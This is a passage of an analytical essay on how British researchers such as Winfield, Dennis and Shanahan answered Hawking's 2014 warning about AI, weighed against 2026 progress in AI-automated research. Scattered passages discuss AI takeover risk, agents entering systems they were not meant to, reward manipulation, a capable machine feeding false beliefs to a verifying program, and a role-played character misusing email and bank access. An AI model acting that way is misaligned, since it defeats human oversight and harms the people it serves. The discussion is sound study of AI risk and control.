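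In his Cranfield talk *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) recalled that until 2014 he had thought an ethical robot impossible. He added that ethical robots were not yet in use in the real world and were unlikely to be for some years.

### From "improbable" to "no"

In March 2014, Winfield answered the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a Robohub article, *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029*. In the later chapter, he made the bolder forecast that they would not be smarter by 2039 or 2049 either. He argued that human intelligence is of several kinds, depends on a body, and takes years of upbringing to develop. More computing power would therefore not be enough, just as 150,000 tons of marble would not be enough to build a cathedral without a design or tools.

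By 2017 Winfield was talking of perhaps hundreds of years. That September euRobotics, a European robotics association, quoted him as saying that future robots might become smarter than people, but that there was "no real risk" of their getting out of control because they would still be machines designed by humans, for humans. This is a much worse argument than the five ifs, because people also designed every machine that has gone out of control.

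In 2023 Winfield signed an open letter asking for a pause in the training of powerful AI systems. He was concerned about fake text and video, their effects on elections, and the carbon emissions from training. In UWE Bristol's *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*, he said he was not worried about the systems becoming more intelligent than humans, because they had no understanding at all of what they produced.

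In June 2025, Winfield gave a talk at the Swindon Science Cafe in which he answered "No" to the question of whether AI itself posed an existential threat, adding that he feared human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence. He did not go back over the five steps to explain why the "improbable" of 2014 had become "no". He described the singularity and its believers in almost the same words as in 2014, and mentioned that Max Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-authors, now wanted the United States and China to stop their companies from building AGI.

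Winfield spent most of the talk on what worried him instead. Companies typically paid content moderators $28,800 a year to watch violence and abuse, while the average salary at Facebook exceeded $250,000. Criminals were using cloned voices to persuade parents that their children had been kidnapped. Earlier that year he had been pleased when a conference in Paris called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which he had lobbied for. He also returned to energy, citing the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Winfield put Sedol's consumption at about 1 watt and AlphaGo's at 50,000. But the 170 kilocalories he says Sedol burned in two hours work out at about 100 watts, so AlphaGo used some 500 times as much power as Sedol, not 50,000 times.

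That is still a lot, and the other harms are also serious. They are good reasons to regulate AI whatever one thinks about superintelligence, but they don't make the five ifs any more or less likely to come true.

### The five steps in late 2026

In 2014 Winfield could say that existing AI systems were each very good at doing just one thing, but the leading models of 2026 write, program, translate and carry out research. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later, and a newer model managed at least sixteen. The models are still much weaker at judging which problems are worth working on, and a robot's body remains far behind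 a person's. One can therefore deny that anyone has built AGI, but the distance to it is no longer comparable to that of faster-than-light travel, which is no closer than it was in 2014. Scaling up also achieved more than Winfield expected. By Anthropic's account, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

The second step, full self-understanding, now looks unnecessary, because AI systems help to build their successors as human engineers do, by writing code and running experiments, without a complete theory of their own workings. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that the head of Anthropic's programming tool had written no code himself for more than two months. By May, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase,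 up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work.

If every step has an even chance, a chain of five steps gives a takeover a probability of about 3 per cent, and a chain of four gives about 6 per cent. Someone who also grants that AGI has arrived, or is about to, has only three steps left and must accept a probability of about 12 per cent.

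Whether AI can improve itself without people is less clear, and here Winfield's argument has held up best. AI has produced strong research results wherever people have already set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup was about three times in May 2025 and 52 times by April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. In another experiment, agents worked on an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

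Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model the previous November. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been good, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

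People still direct the work. At OpenAI they set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to develop, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reports that it thinks full self-improvement cannot currently be achieved safely. Anthropic says that it has not reached full self-improvement and that reaching it is not inevitable. Its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so review has become the bottleneck. Winfield argued that the growing difficulty of the research would slow progress, but this limit comes from the speed of human reviewers, and a company can remove it by letting machines do the reviewing.

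The slowdown Winfield himself predicted is harder to detect. The length of task that models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. However, laboratories have also put more money, computing power and AI labour into each new model, which can hide an increase in the difficulty of making progress. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) called the superintelligence thesis a speculative hypothesis, inflated by a financial bubble. Evidence from 2026 has made the thesis less speculative, at least regarding AI's part in AI research. The claim about a bubble concerns investors, who can overvalue a technology that works. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who advises the British government, took a position close to Winfield's original one when he spoke to Shao (2026) for *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*. He said he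 was not mainly concerned with existential risk but wanted researchers to keep studying self-improvement.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so it is impossible to observe whether one would seize resources. But AI agents have already got into computer systems that their developers never meant them to enter, as Shao also reported.

Winfield wrote as if "we" would decide whether to pull the plug, but in 2026 several companies in more than one country are building these machines, and each controls its own. Anthropic says that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A single company could stop on its own, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company was ahead. A joint halt would require each company to check that the others had stopped, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

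## How researchers answered the BBC interview, December 2014 to February 2015

Within days of Hawking's BBC interview, reporters and university press offices had gathered replies from British researchers. The BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, alongside Hawking. On 6 December the news agency AFP carried a report by Ingham and Mollard (2014), *Artificial intelligence*, which quoted Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds; Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University; and Nick Bostrom. It also quoted a book by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, replied in its *Viewpoint*, and Murray Shanahan spoke to the BBC. Tony Prescott and Joanna Bryson, who later argued over whether robots are just tools, commented in early 2015.

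These people were answering different questions, though newspapers could easily sort them into supporters and opponents of Hawking. The table separates four of the questions. A dash means the person's reply did not address that question.

| | How soon? | Is it possible? | What harm? | What to do now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | A very long way off | – | – | Start thinking about Hawking's issues |
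| Dennis | Nowhere near | – | Ethical problems of existing systems | Prove that robots' decisions meet requirements |
| Cohn | Not in his lifetime | Needs common sense | – | – |
| Tucker | Nothing yet comes close | Very difficult | – | – |
| Carpenter | The next few decades | Yes | Unknowable, conceivably destruction | – |
| Prescott | A long time | – | Takeover unlikely | Monitor progress |
| Bryson | – | – | Damage that people do with AI | Keep regulating ourselves |
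| Armstrong | Past forecasts all failed | – | – | Research on making AI do what people want |
| Bostrom | Not immediate | Yes | Existential risk | The same research |

### Timing, and how the forecasts fared

Hawking's critics and the people who shared his concerns gave similar answers on timing. Dennis said researchers were "nowhere near close" to the AI Hawking had in mind, and Bostrom told AFP that the threat was not immediate. Ben Medlock, a co-founder of SwiftKey, advised the BBC to be very sceptical of talk of imminent full AI, but he welcomed Hawking's intervention. Carpenter, whom the BBC had presented as one of the less pessimistic, gave the earliest date.

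Earlier in the year, Shanahan had said that human-level AI was still "a very long way" off, when he denied that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. The chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and in June 2014 it fooled enough judges at the Royal Society for the organisers to announce that it had passed. They took their pass mark from Turing's 1950 prediction that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

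Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, replied that Shanahan was "just plain wrong" to link the test to human-level intelligence. They joked that, if he were right, there must be some length of conversation between five and ten minutes at which humanity is doomed. But neither side thought that Eugene Goostman was close to human-level AI. Warwick had said a good deal in 1997 about the separate question of what a real human-level machine would do.

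Armstrong had written that forecasts of AI within 15 to 25 years had been common since 1956, and that none had come true. This is some reason to think the problem is harder than it first looked, but a better reason to distrust any predicted date, including a distant one.

Researchers' 2014 estimates that full AI was decades away now look much too long. Cohn said it was many decades away at the rate of progress then, but progress has since sped up. He thought machines lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets people cope with noise, movement and clutter. The leading models of 2026 show a good deal of common sense in conversation and computer work, although robots still struggle in cluttered rooms.

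In the World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*, Prescott cited a judge at an annual Turing test contest who thought success was decades away. He also discussed a test by Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, in which a machine must create something that meets a set of arbitrary constraints. Riedl's example was a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. Prescott thought it would be a long time before these tests showed anything except how far machines had to go. Any leading chatbot of 2026 can write that story in seconds. Prescott had already doubted that the test measured creativity, so he could fairly say that passing it proves little, but he had not expected machines to pass so soon.

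Researchers' collective forecasts have also moved. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. Their combined answers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing site from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model, without help. AI agents were doing both kinds of work by 2026. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. It would be unwise to plan around a date that can shift that far in a year.

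### Whether full AI is possible, and what harm it might do

None of the nine said that full AI was impossible. Tucker came closest, arguing that the drive to survive, which evolution had given people, was key to AI and very difficult to build into a machine. The models of 2026 are very capable, although nobody set out to give them such a drive. If Bostrom is right, a machine would not need one to resist being switched off either.

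Carpenter was betting that AI would be a force for good, but he said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. Hawking had claimed only that full AI could end the human race, so Carpenter agreed with him on this point.

Prescott doubted that AI would take over, because he thought people would always use improved AI to improve themselves, so a malevolent machine would have to outwit humans and their loyal AI together. As evidence, he said that teams of humans and computers beat either alone at chess, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. A larger problem is that his argument assumes the humans' AI is loyal. Making a very capable machine reliably loyal would mean solving the control problem, and until people do that, their own AI may be no more trustworthy than the malevolent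 one. Prescott's argument works better against a single rogue machine in a world of well-behaved ones of similar ability.

Bryson (2015) objected in The Observer to the idea that AI would "take over". She wrote that AI makes people smarter and that it is wrong to think of it as alien, which is how Hawking and his co-authors had described superintelligence that spring. She grouped AI with climate change, the loss of species and nuclear weapons as dangers that people create as they get cleverer. She asked whether people could keep regulating themselves well enough to avoid serious damage. She thought they were doing pretty well so far, but said nobody could guarantee against mistakes.

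This fits her view that makers are responsible for their robots, and it is far from complacent, since nuclear weapons could kill a great many people without wanting anything. But like the Principles of Robotics, it assumes that regulators will remain able to regulate.

Others thought the most immediate harm was military. Alex Leveringhaus, a moral philosopher at Oxford, published a report on robotic weapons with a colleague in the week of Hawking's interview. He described a weapon that could fly into an area, look for targets and attack without anyone pressing a button, though he thought artillery had raised similar questions long before. He too welcomed Hawking's intervention. Albrecht (2015) wrote in *Is artificial intelligence safe for humanity?*, an essay for a student-run science magazine at Edinburgh, that the film scenarios were distant but that lethal autonomous weapons were already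 a potential threat. Noel Sharkey, who also commented in February 2015, was by then campaigning against such weapons.

### The open letter of January 2015

Shanahan believed human-level AI was remote, but he told the BBC that researchers should start thinking about the issues Hawking had raised. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre, announced on 11 January that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed a call for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Bostrom, as well as Hawking and Shanahan, who both advised the centre.

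The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for AI systems that do what people want them to do. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, which helps explain who was willing to sign. The signatories include Armstrong; Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London company DeepMind; Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford; and Margaret Boden, who had helped draft the Principles of Robotics. Because the text is so mild, a signature is little evidence of how much someone feared a takeover, but the list shows that people with very different fears could endorse the same research.

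Dennis worked in formal methods, a branch of computer science listed in the letter. Her research therefore belonged to the programme Hawking was supporting, although she had told the public not to panic about his warning.

### Dennis's search-and-rescue robot

Dennis was the only one of the nine to describe a method. She said her Liverpool group was using mathematics to prove that the intelligent parts of a system "can't do anything unexpected". One of her examples was making sure that search-and-rescue robots do not leave a building until they have searched every room.

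The technique is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program always meets a stated requirement. Winfield had tested his ethical robot by running it and counting the failures. Verification aims to cover every possible run of the program, including those no tester would think to try.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues worked through a simplified version of the rescue example. They divided the robot into a control system that runs the motors and sensors and a separate program that makes the decisions. They verified only the decision-making program, which keeps an explicit list of beliefs, such as "this square is empty", along with goals and plans that depend on those beliefs.

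In the example, an earthquake has buried a person somewhere on a grid of nine squares, and the robot can detect the person only from the same square. It moves from one unchecked square to another. It may leave once it believes that it has found the person or that the whole area is empty.

The team ran the actual program inside a model checker, software that follows every path a program could take. Each time the program consulted its sensors, the checker considered both possible answers, that the robot saw a human and that it did not. The team therefore needed no detailed model of the rubble, because they checked the robot's decisions for every combination of reports it might receive. They established two requirements:

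1. The robot never believes it can leave unless it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
2. If the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares.

Both requirements concern what the robot believes. To prove that it would actually find someone, the team had to add three assumptions: the sensors are accurate, the motors take the robot where it thinks it is going, and the person stays still. The proof fails if the person can move. For example, a survivor could crawl from an unsearched square into the top-left square after the robot has checked it. The robot would then search the rest, conclude that the area is empty and leave, meeting both requirements without finding the survivor.

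Dennis and her colleagues acknowledged that any guarantees are about the system's decisions, not its external effects. Their approach makes the assumptions explicit, so a rescue team can ask whether survivors really keep still. Dennis's press reply was less precise. The proof shows only that the robot believes it has searched every room, and it allows the robot to leave early if it believes it has found someone. A proof also cannot rule out everything unexpected, because it covers only the requirements that somebody thought to write down.

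Three days after Hawking's interview, researchers met in Sheffield to start a project called Verifiable Autonomy (2014), with Winfield leading the Bristol part. The following April, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, extended the method to Winfield's consequence engine to check the robot's ethical choices as well as its search plans. In slides from the same month, the University of Liverpool (2015) team said establishing a robot's safety would take proof, simulation and testing together. The approach is still in use. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which presents an architecture for robots in dangerous settings, uses the same model checker to verify an agent responsible for a safety function.

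Verification is attractive as an answer to Hawking because it offers a proof about every possible run of a machine too dangerous to test. But it depends on a program whose beliefs and plans are written in a form the checker can read. The behaviour of a large neural network comes from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read off a list of its beliefs. Engineers can instead verify a simpler program that vets what the network proposes to do. But that program also acts on its own beliefs, and a much cleverer machine might be able to give it false ones. Dennis did not claim to have solved this problem, which she considered remote.

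### How the replies became a quarrel

Universities and broadcasters often made the replies sound more opposed to Hawking than they were. In Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking*, the press office described Shanahan as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook", above a video that briefly introduced AI. Readers could not tell from either that Shanahan wanted researchers to take up Hawking's questions.

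Cleverbot's inventor, Carpenter, was described in the caption to another video, the BBC's *Artificial Intelligence*, as someone who "disagrees" with Hawking that AI could end the human race, although Carpenter had allowed for that possibility. Prescott's claim that a takeover was "unlikely" appeared under a headline that read AI "isn't a threat to humankind". Ingham and Mollard placed Armstrong among the experts who cautioned against alarmism, though his job was to study the dangers of advanced AI. His remark about failed forecasts sounds dismissive on its own, but much less so in a book called *Smarter than Us*.

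### What surveys add

Even accurate press quotations cannot show how opinion was divided among British researchers, because reporters choose whom to call and which sentences to print, and they seldom ask everyone the same question. Cohn, for example, may have had firm views on what to do about long-term risk, but AFP's report does not include any.

The best available check is a survey by University College London (UCL), first published in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 replies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. When asked what one thing worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious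 use came first, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention given to long-term risk, and it does show that extinction is not what most researchers worry about most. But the percentages depend on how finely the team divided the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) separately from existential risk (3 per cent). Together these come to about 10 per cent, nearly level with malicious use, though the true figure is somewhat lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure gives an incomplete picture.

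The survey also suggests that beliefs about AGI are related to worries about it. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. About 5 per cent of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed, who were much more likely to worry about hype. Those who agreed were also more in favour of developing AI quickly. Tech Brew (2025) reported that, in the whole sample, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour.

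The survey is a limited guide to the views of British researchers. About 11 per cent of the respondents who named a country, a little over 400 people, worked in the UK, and O'Donovan and colleagues report only that they found no substantial difference between this group and the rest. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited completed the survey. The team drew its sample from four subject categories in an online archive of papers. Robotics has its own category there and was not one of the four, so roboticists like Winfield and Prescott could have been invited only if they had also published in one of those four. The answers date from summer 2024, before much of the progress that has made the long forecasts look wrong.

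The 3 per cent figure also doesn't settle the argument of 2014, because people can worry most about jobs and still think extinction likely enough to deserve research. When Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters, which they are not, and the record of timing forecasts supports this objection. The answers are still evidence of what researchers believe, even if they are unreliable as forecasts.

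*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) bears more directly on the British dispute. Field, then on a fellowship in Cambridge, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip maker that machines with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves. The least worried experts also tended to know least about the arguments. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

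## Murray Shanahan's case for preparing early

Murray Shanahan took superintelligence seriously before Hawking's warnings made headlines. He began writing a book on the subject in about 2013, and he held a discussion with Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society of Arts in July 2014, according to *Outreach*, Imperial College London's list of his public appearances. That December he told the BBC that AI researchers saw no substantial worry, that the public saw a much bigger one, and that the right place to be was probably in between, as quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Murray Shanahan*. He spent the next two years working out what a researcher who held that view should do.

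### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The open letter of January 2015 came out of a conference that Shanahan had helped to organise. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, held it in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January, with support from the existential risk centre in Cambridge. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. Four of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in Britain: Shanahan and the three founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google had bought their London company the year before for £400 million.

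One session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke, and Shanahan sat on the panel with Legg and Vernor Vinge. Other sessions covered jobs, the law and military systems. The attendee biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include Margaret Boden and several of Bostrom's Oxford colleagues, but not Alan Winfield or Noel Sharkey, the best-known British sceptics.

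More than 11,000 people eventually signed the letter, which called for research on making AI do what people want. The British signatories included Martin Rees and Huw Price of the Cambridge centre, the machine-learning researchers Michael Osborne of Oxford and Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision at Imperial. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues, explained why he had signed. He thought the most serious risks would come from very smart systems further in the future, but argued that better ways of controlling complex systems made sense even to people who didn't worry about superintelligence.

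The letter was short, and the detail was in an attached list of research priorities. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, drafted the list with two of Hawking's co-authors, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. In the version that the Future of Life Institute group published that winter, they divided the technical work into four questions: whether the engineers built the system right, whether they built the right system, whether outsiders can tamper with it, and whether people can still fix it if it turns out wrong.

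A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the second question. If its designers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, for ever. The program has no bug, but its designers should have asked for a clean floor instead.

Dewey and his co-authors pointed to Dennis's proofs about robots' decisions and to Winfield's ethical robot as work on checking that engineers have built a system correctly.

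The authors justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. People pay a modest premium because the chance of a fire is not negligible, and few experts would claim with great confidence that the chance of very general AI was negligible. They also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The failed AI forecasts that Armstrong listed are the same kind of evidence for the other side. The insurance argument still holds, since it needs only a non-negligible chance, but it justifies only modest spending on the research.

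The sum spent on preparing in 2015 was certainly modest. CSER, the Cambridge centre, reported that Musk gave $10 million for research grants. An article about the letter, published by CRASSH, a humanities research centre in Cambridge, put human-level AI decades or possibly centuries away and added that "we need that time". Progress since then suggests that this estimate was too relaxed and that the article was wise to stress the need for time.

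Preparing for a machine that nobody has designed means guessing what it will be like, and some of the list's guesses were poor. One concern was that a machine that redesigned itself could not use formal logic in the obvious way to prove its successor trustworthy, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The makers of the leading models of 2026 do not offer such proofs at all. But the list also included a warning that capable systems might manipulate their reward signals, much as the vacuum cleaner does, and developers who train neural networks by reward now struggle with this problem.

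### "Minds Like Ours"

In February 2015 Shanahan gave a lecture in Cambridge, *Minds Like Ours* (2015), on what kind of advanced machine it would be wise to build. Writers on AI risk often warn against anthropomorphism, or seeing human characteristics in things that are not human. Shanahan agreed with this warning for machines designed from first principles. He argued that such a machine would reach its goals in ways that were hard to predict and therefore hard to control, especially if it could improve its own design. But he said engineers could deliberately make a machine human-like as well as human-level, most obviously by basing its architecture on the human brain, and it might then be capable of empathy.

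Until about 2000, Shanahan worked in the classical tradition in AI, which represents knowledge in explicit symbols and rules. After that he wrote programs that mimic networks in the brain. In an interview with Mendoza, a writer at Imperial, he used Bostrom's paperclip maker to explain the danger of a very smart machine that is not human-like.

People share a huge number of limits that nobody writes down. A worker in a paperclip factory, for example, knows without being told not to use the neighbours as raw material. People also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. A human-like machine might have the same limits, and people might be able to predict it in the same way.

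A human mind may require more than a human brain. In his 2010 book, *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, Shanahan argued that thinking centres on a creature with a body rehearsing the results of its actions. A brain-like machine with no body or childhood could behave quite strangely even if its wiring were human. Giving it a body and an upbringing would take years, and a competitor building from first principles would have no reason to wait.

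If the project succeeded anyway, the machine would be modelled on the human brain, and human minds are capable of massacre as well as empathy. Warwick's scenario of human farms gave the machines no motive, but a machine like this could well inherit one, so Shanahan's proposal makes that fear more plausible. Empathy is also selective, since people feel it most readily for those close to them. It can even serve cruelty, as when a torturer uses his knowledge of what his victim feels.

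No human being has had the power that a superintelligence would have. Societies restrain cruel people with police, courts and elections, which work because no individual is much stronger than everyone else together. An unusually decent human mind would be a better starting point for a superintelligence than an average one, but nobody knows how it would behave after a thousandfold increase in ability.

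Shanahan himself raised the other difficulty, asking whether we really want to create something capable of suffering as well as empathy. Software can be copied, so a single mistake might produce a million sufferers. The possibility of suffering also undermines the safety case, because if a machine can suffer and wants to go on living, switching it off or rewriting its character starts to look like killing or brainwashing. The more fully the proposal succeeded, the weaker people's right to control the result would be. Joanna Bryson's rule, never to build a robot to which its owner would owe anything, would forbid the project altogether.

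One way out would be a machine with empathy but no feelings. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, thinks consciousness is more likely a property of living things than of computation (*The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, 2026). If he is right, a brain simulated on a computer would not suffer. But its empathy would then consist of working out what people feel and acting accordingly, and a con artist can also work out what people feel. Caring about those feelings would make the machine safe, though nobody has shown that caring requires consciousness or that consciousness would produce it. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) attributes the idea that a conscious AI would be an existential threat to a confusion between consciousness and intelligence. The hope that a conscious AI would be safe needs the same scrutiny.

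### *The Technological Singularity*

Shanahan's book *The technological singularity* (Shanahan, 2015) appeared that August. It has chapters on two routes to human-level AI, whole brain emulation and engineering. Emulation, the extreme form of the human-like approach, would mean mapping a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Engineering ranges from systems that borrow ideas from biology to ones built from scratch.

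The publisher's summary, as printed by OverDrive, attributes the mid-century date often associated with the book to "some singularity theorists" and explains that Shanahan meant to explore scenarios, not to make predictions. He was less specific about timing in an interview for Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*, where he spoke of the possibility that human-level AI would arrive some time this century.

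Shanahan was bolder about what would follow human-level AI, arguing that the step to superintelligence could be very rapid. Brain emulation shows one way this might happen without the chain of ever-better designs that I. J. Good imagined. If a computer ran a copy of a good engineer's brain at ten times normal speed, the copy would do ten years' thinking in one year, and a hundred copies would do a thousand years' worth. The real gain would be smaller, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments, factories and other people. But Winfield's argument that each increase in intelligence is harder than the last does not apply to this route, because the copies need not be more intelligent than the original.

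Shanahan told Imperial that discussion should start now, even if human-level AI was decades away, because the consequences were potentially so great. He said people could not know whether it would be human-like or alien, but they could "make educated guesses, and prepare accordingly". According to the summary of his book on the website of the bookseller Powell's, the singularity is both an existential threat and an existential opportunity, and people must imagine both to bring about the better outcome.

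Unlike Hawking's alien comparison, Shanahan's argument doesn't assume that superintelligence is coming. It supports only preparation in proportion to what is at stake, and discussion and research cost little. But it doesn't establish when a modest effort should become a large one, so a government that fully accepted it in 2015 could have funded a few professors and concluded that it had done enough.

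Shanahan also objected to ridicule. In a passage from the book quoted by Wyatt (2020) in *The Technological Singularity*, he warns that it is "all too easy to mock such views", which combine the extrapolation of existing trends with established science and a few fairly conservative philosophical assumptions. The extrapolation is the weakest of these because trends stop, though this one had not stopped by 2026.

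### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The Leverhulme Centre, which Hawking opened in October 2016, closely matched Shanahan's outlook. Cambridge led it, with partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley, and Shanahan led Imperial's part. That same month he spoke at the Cambridge Union, the university's debating society, against the motion "This House Fears the Rise of Artificial Intelligence". He thought people could prepare for AI without fearing it, and told Mendoza that he was as excited about building it as he had been when he read Asimov as a boy.

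The centre studied near and distant problems together. Imperial's work included making machines' decisions open to inspection. Shanahan's example was a program that had learned to tell jaguars from leopards and cheetahs, and then identified a sofa with a jaguar-print cover as a jaguar. It had presumably learned to recognise the pattern of the fur and made little use of the animal's shape, which nobody could tell from its correct answers. The same fault would matter much more in a program that recommended medical treatment or an arrest, and most in a very capable machine that behaved well during testing for the wrong reasons.

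Shanahan also worked with Nicky Clayton and Lucy Cheke, Cambridge researchers who study intelligent animals such as crows, on a project exploring what the philosopher Aaron Sloman called "the space of possible minds". Its results included a 2020 paper on AI and the common sense of animals, which he wrote with Cheke and two others. The project gave him a way of thinking about machines that might have minds unlike human ones. At the time, he told Mendoza that the most sophisticated robot no more had a mind than a toaster did, but that it would be reckless to ignore human-level AI as a possible outcome of current research.

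### DeepMind and the language models

In 2017 Shanahan joined DeepMind and kept his chair at Imperial. He negotiated the joint post because he was concerned that technology companies were draining universities of staff. The move put a leading advocate of preparing for human-level AI inside a company that was trying to build it. This was consistent with his earlier position, since he had never argued against building it and had organised the Puerto Rico conference with DeepMind's founders. But a critic can fairly ask how freely an employee will discuss the dangers of their employer's main product.

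In 2018 Shanahan said there was still no need to panic about a takeover, because AGI would take several conceptual breakthroughs and nobody could know when they would come. In 2020 he said that AI lacked the common sense of a human child.

Large language models, which came later and underlie modern chatbots, fitted neither of the alternatives in his 2015 lecture. They learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, so they converse like people although nobody modelled them closely on the brain. Shanahan and his colleagues proposed in 2023 that users should think of a chatbot's conversation as role play. A model that can continue any kind of text can supply the lines of any character, and the helpful assistant is one of those characters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this idea as a way of describing human-like talk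 without assuming a human-like self behind it. It treats machine consciousness as an open question but does not accept fluent conversation as enough evidence for it.

A model that is role-playing can still be dangerous. If it plays a character desperate to survive and has access to email and a bank account, it could do whatever harm the character would do. The role-play account also leaves open the question of suffering. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters may be real, with minds that emerge as user and model each try to predict the other. If so, showing that the model feels nothing would not rule out suffering, because the character might suffer.

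Shanahan set out his latest view in a lecture at University College London in May 2026, which ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026) reported in translation. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he prefers to ask how people use a word such as "understand" and whether that use suits the new case. When his car's navigation system lags behind, his wife may say that it thinks they are still in the car park. Everyone knows what she means and would agree on reflection that the device has no idea what a car park is. A chatbot can discuss the boiler in his house at length and intelligently, so it is much harder to say that it has no idea what a boiler is. He still hesitates to say that a model which only exchanges text really knows things, because it cannot check its words against the world. He thinks models that can search the web, see or control a robot have a better claim to knowledge.

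He also described how a language model adds 36 and 59, which researchers at Anthropic had worked out by examining its internal activity. One part of the model estimates the answer while another finds the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Shanahan was willing to call this a peculiar kind of understanding. The peculiarity matters for control because a machine that reaches the right answers by unfamiliar methods may also fail in unexpected ways.

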